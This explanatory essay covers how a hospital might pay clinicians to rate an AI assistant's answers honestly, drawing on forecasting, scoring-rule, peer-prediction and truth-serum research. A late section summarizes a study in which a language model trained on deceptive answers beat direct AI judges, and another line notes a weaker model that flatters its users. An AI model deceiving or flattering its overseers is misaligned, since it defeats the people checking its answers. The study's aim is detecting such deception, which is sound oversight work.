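*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of forecasts from the channel's website with the weather at 42 places in the United States. The site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained 5.5% of those times. Across all same-day forecasts, the stated chance averaged 23%, and it rained 18% of the time.

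Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, quotes the journalist Nate Silver's explanation that people don't mind when predicted rain doesn't fall, but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, said that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble."

Bickel and Kim, who had Rose's help in understanding the forecasting process, attributed the bias to the software instead. Forecasters chose a description such as "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the probability to match it. The program seemed to treat all chances below about 30% as nearly the same. The data establish the bias, and Rose's remark gives a motive for it, but nobody has shown how much of the bias came from that motive.

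Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 stock analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Employers rewarded accuracy, since extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up to a prestigious house. But the most optimistic tenth of analysts were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down, even after adjustment for accuracy. About 2.7% of experienced analysts at less prestigious houses moved up in a typical year, so a 90% increase would raise their chance to roughly 5%.

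Optimistic forecasts help a brokerage house sell shares and win banking business. When an analyst's own employer had taken a company public, accuracy counted for less and optimism for more, though the evidence for this is weaker. The study is observational, so optimistic analysts may also have had other qualities that employers wanted. A hospital that has paid for an assistant could unintentionally put similar pressure on its clinicians.

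Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts across 200 questions. The project also identified its best forecasters, so the result doesn't show how much scoring for accuracy contributed.

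In a randomized experiment for *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast quantities such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They told one group that the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100, and another that they would draw the winners at random. Scoring helped modestly, as the typical member of the first group was more accurate by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

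### Answering for reasons or for results

An organization can also hold people accountable without paying them. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they expect to justify their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. When they know the audience's opinion, they tend to shift their own toward it. A clinician who has to explain her ratings to the assistant's main champion knows what he thinks of it, so her ratings may shift toward his view.

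Psychologists had generally advised holding people accountable for their process, meaning how they reached a judgment, because accountability for results seemed to make judgments worse. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) qualified this advice. The researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for results were more accurate than those who answered for process, but process accountability led people to share more useful knowledge. A hospital could use both by asking raters for a reason and scoring their verdicts when it learns whether the answers were true.

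### Paying for probabilities when the truth arrives

For those answers, the hospital can ask each rater for the probability that the answer is correct and apply the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that favors honest reports. It can check answers against a biopsy or a blinded panel's verdict on a random sample. If the panel checks 4% of answers, the hospital can pay 25 times as much for each checked rating as it would if the panel checked every answer. Raters who don't know which answers the panel will check have the same reason to be honest about all of them.

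A reward for honesty has to compete with whatever the rater gains from a favorable report. Suppose the hospital pays α × (1 − Brier score), and moving her report from 0% to 100% would be worth b to the rater in goodwill, in equal steps. If her real belief is p, her best report is

p + b / (2α)

If she thinks an answer has a 30% chance of being correct and b is $4, she does best by reporting 50% when α is $10 and 35% when α is $40. Larger payments shrink the bias but never remove it. With a yes-or-no verdict, a large enough payment can remove it, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. They warn that the same payment may also make raters work harder than the task is worth.

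### Test items with known answers

The hospital can also mix in answers that a panel has already labeled, partly to catch raters who have stopped reading. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies such items as a way to motivate paid annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that unmonitored annotators will drift into choosing at random to save effort, even if they mean no harm, and models the contract a company could offer to get better work.

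If 88% of the assistant's answers are correct and the hospital draws test items at random, a clinician who approves everything will get 88% right. Half of the test items should therefore be incorrect answers. On 20 such items, that clinician gets exactly 10 right. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 99% chance of getting at least 15 right, and one who guesses has a 2% chance.

A physician who believes that bronchitis needs an antibiotic will fail a test item about it however much the hospital pays him, because he is already reporting what he believes. The item is still useful, because the hospital can use the result to give his ratings on the subject less weight. But raters may recognize test items, and cases with firmly established answers tend to be the easy ones.

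*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a test that needs no labels. A system shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. Suppose that model gives the better answer to 80% of questions. A user who picks the better answer 90% of the time would choose that model 74% of the time, while a user who guesses would choose it 50% of the time. The test could backfire if the weaker model flatters its users, which is the case a hospital worries about.

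### Why paying for agreement fails

Most answers never get a firm label, so the hospital may be tempted to pay raters for agreeing with one another, but this can reward them for misreporting what they believe. Suppose a clinician thinks an answer is wrong but expects 80% of her colleagues to approve it. If she earns $1 for matching a randomly chosen colleague, she can expect 80 cents for approving and 20 cents for rejecting. She is then paid more to approve an answer she thinks is wrong, and it is the kind of answer that misleads most users.

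Miller and colleagues' peer prediction method removes this incentive by treating each verdict as a forecast of a colleague's verdict. Suppose half of the answers to a type of question are good, and clinicians approve 85% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones. If one clinician approves an answer, the next has a 71% chance of approving it. If she rejects it, the chance is 54%. The hospital calculates these probabilities itself and pays her the logarithm of the probability, given her verdict, of the verdict the colleague actually gave.

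| | Colleague approves | Colleague rejects | Average for a rater who thinks the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She approves** | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 | −0.75 |
| **She rejects** | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 | −0.69 |

She still expects her colleague to approve, but rejecting now pays better because it leads to the forecast she believes. She doesn't have to calculate anything. The hospital can add a constant to every payment so that nobody's pay is negative.

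The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The hospital has to know how common good answers are and how often clinicians approve each kind, and the clinicians have to accept those figures. Among answers of the same quality, one clinician's impression must not help predict another's. Clinicians must care about average pay rather than risk, and each must expect the others to be honest. The incentive is also small. In the example, honesty raises a clinician's score by 0.06 on average, while a colleague's verdict can move it by 0.90. Miller and colleagues suggest reducing this noise by averaging the score over comparisons with several colleagues.

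Honest rating is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change, but so is approving everything. If all the clinicians approve everything, each scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest, so they would earn more by approving answers without reading them. Miller and colleagues offer several defenses. The hospital can fund each rater's payment from another's, so that the group as a whole can't gain by colluding. It can wait until the ratings are in before choosing which colleague each rater is matched with. It can also look for suspicious patterns in the ratings and send the answers involved to an outside expert.

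### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the hospital to know the approval rates. Each rater gives a verdict and predicts what share of colleagues will give each verdict. The verdict then earns an information score:

information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose the raters predicted that 20% would reject an answer, and 30% do. Rejecting earns ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and approving earns ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The clinician who thought the answer was wrong no longer loses by being in the minority.

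A rater who thinks an answer is bad can't know beforehand that rejections will be surprisingly common, but she has reason to expect it. People reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so those who reject an answer predict more rejections than those who approve it. She therefore expects the average prediction of rejections to be too low. With the approval rates from the peer-prediction example, she can expect an information score of about 0.15 for rejecting the answer and −0.19 for approving it.

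Raters in a small minority can still score well. If only 5% of clinicians notice an error and reject the answer, and the group predicted 2%, each rejection scores 0.92. Prelec and colleagues (2017) also compare actual votes with predicted ones, but use the comparison to choose an answer. Suppose 60% of people would vote yes in the actual world and 90% in another possible one, and nobody knows which world they are in. Predictions will fall between 60% and 90%, so "no" gets more votes than predicted, and their rule selects it although most people voted yes. A hospital could send an answer to an expert whenever rejections exceed the prediction.

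The serum assumes that raters start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. It also needs many raters, and most of the hospital's answers have at most one. Raters can also all approve everything and predict that everyone will. Their information score is then ln 1, or zero, compared with an average of about 0.08 for honest raters in the example. Honest raters score higher, unlike in basic peer prediction, but perhaps not by enough to justify five minutes' reading. Clinicians also may not trust a logarithmic formula they can't check. Lehmann (2024), in a review of these methods, suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

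### Predicting a better panel

Reciprocal scoring is a simpler method that splits forecasters with good records into separate groups and scores each person by how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. In Karger and colleagues' online experiment, a third group of participants could win the $100 prizes if their forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people identified as highly accurate in an earlier tournament. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations of the unscored group.

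| Basis of the score | Central forecast | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| What actually happened | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| What actually happened (17 superforecasters) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting the event for the central forecast, and slightly less well for the full range. This is the best evidence for any of the methods that work without a known truth. But the participants were predicting people whose skill had already been tested against real events, so the result doesn't show that ordinary raters could keep each other honest.

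Karger and colleagues describe how rewarding forecasters for agreement could fail. If three forecasters win a prize for agreeing, they can all submit zero, all submit a figure from a quick search, or all do serious work. In each case, no one gains by being the only one to switch. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does serious work, only serious work earns the prize.

Private knowledge is the harder problem for a hospital. A forecaster who has read an article that the other group won't find scores better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. For a panel of three physicians, that chance is 73%. A specialist who spots a subtle error that the panel misses would lose money by reporting it. The hospital should let her attach her evidence for the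 panel to read before it votes.

### Recent tests on annotators and language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replaced the raters with language models. They score an answer by how much it helps a small model predict another model's answer to the same question:

score = log P(other answer, given this one) − log P(other answer)

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then restored most of the lost accuracy by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The model used to compute the scores had only 135 million parameters, yet this worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction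 still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger.

These results are impressive for such a weak supervisor, but the deception was artificial. Four copies of a model supplied the answers, and the researchers had told one of them to deceive, so honest answers could support one another. If all the copies had shared a false belief, each copy's answer would have helped predict the others. Qiu and colleagues prove that a participant who lies alone gains nothing when all participants share starting beliefs, and gains little when the pool is large and varied enough. They leave collusion as an open problem.

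*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that employers rarely pay in exact proportion to a score, which matters more for human raters. Suppose the hospital gives a bonus for any peer-prediction score above −0.5. In the table of peer-prediction scores, only approving can score that high, so a clinician who wants the bonus approves everything. Zhang and colleagues look for scores under which honesty gives at least as good a chance of passing every threshold as dishonesty does. They find that no existing method guarantees this without strong assumptions, and they offer a new one that does so for yes-or-no judgments. An older remedy, which Miller and colleagues describe, is to pay in lottery tickets, so that a higher score means a better chance of one fixed prize.

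Some raters care more about how the trained model behaves than about their payment. A physician who wants the assistant to recommend antibiotics can reject every answer that advises against them, regardless of quality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes research on training rules under which raters gain nothing from this kind of exaggeration. These rules involve a trade-off with the quality of the final model.

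### Rating at work

Clinicians have little time, and rewarding them for the number of ratings encourages them to rush. Miller and colleagues report that staff at the news site Slashdot, where users earned points for rating comments, noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments. A hospital should pay for the time a careful rating takes and not set targets for the number of ratings.

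Scoring every clinician individually would also take too long. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, separating skilled forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 questions. A clinician who rates ten answers a month, of which the panel checks 4%, would need about 20 years to reach 100 checked ratings. If eight clinicians instead split the 400 answers audited each month, rating 50 each before the panel judges them, each would have 100 checked ratings after two months. This would take each of them about four hours a month, which the hospital can schedule and pay for.

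Junior staff have the most to lose from an unpopular verdict. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, at the same level of accuracy, over forecasts that departed from the consensus. A resident who disagrees with a department head faces similar pressure to conform, so the panels' rule of recording first verdicts separately should apply to everyday ratings too.

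Anonymity removes much of this pressure, but a hospital that doesn't know who gave a rating can't reward accuracy or discount a careless rater. Instead, it can give each rater a code and have an office outside the clinical hierarchy keep the list of names, make the payments and send each person their own score. Managers would see only totals, and only for groups of perhaps ten or more, since a hospital's only cardiologist could be identified from the totals for a smaller group. The hospital should also promise not to use ratings in performance reviews or in investigations of a clinician's decisions, because a physician who has already followed a bad answer would otherwise have a good reason not to reject it.

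The hospital can measure whether its clinicians feel such pressure by randomly assigning half of them to rate under their own names, visible to their department head, and the other half to rate under a code. Both groups would rate the same test items. If clinicians approve 46% of the wrong items under their names and 36% under a code, the hospital would need about 380 ratings of wrong items in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need somewhat more ratings if each clinician rates many items.
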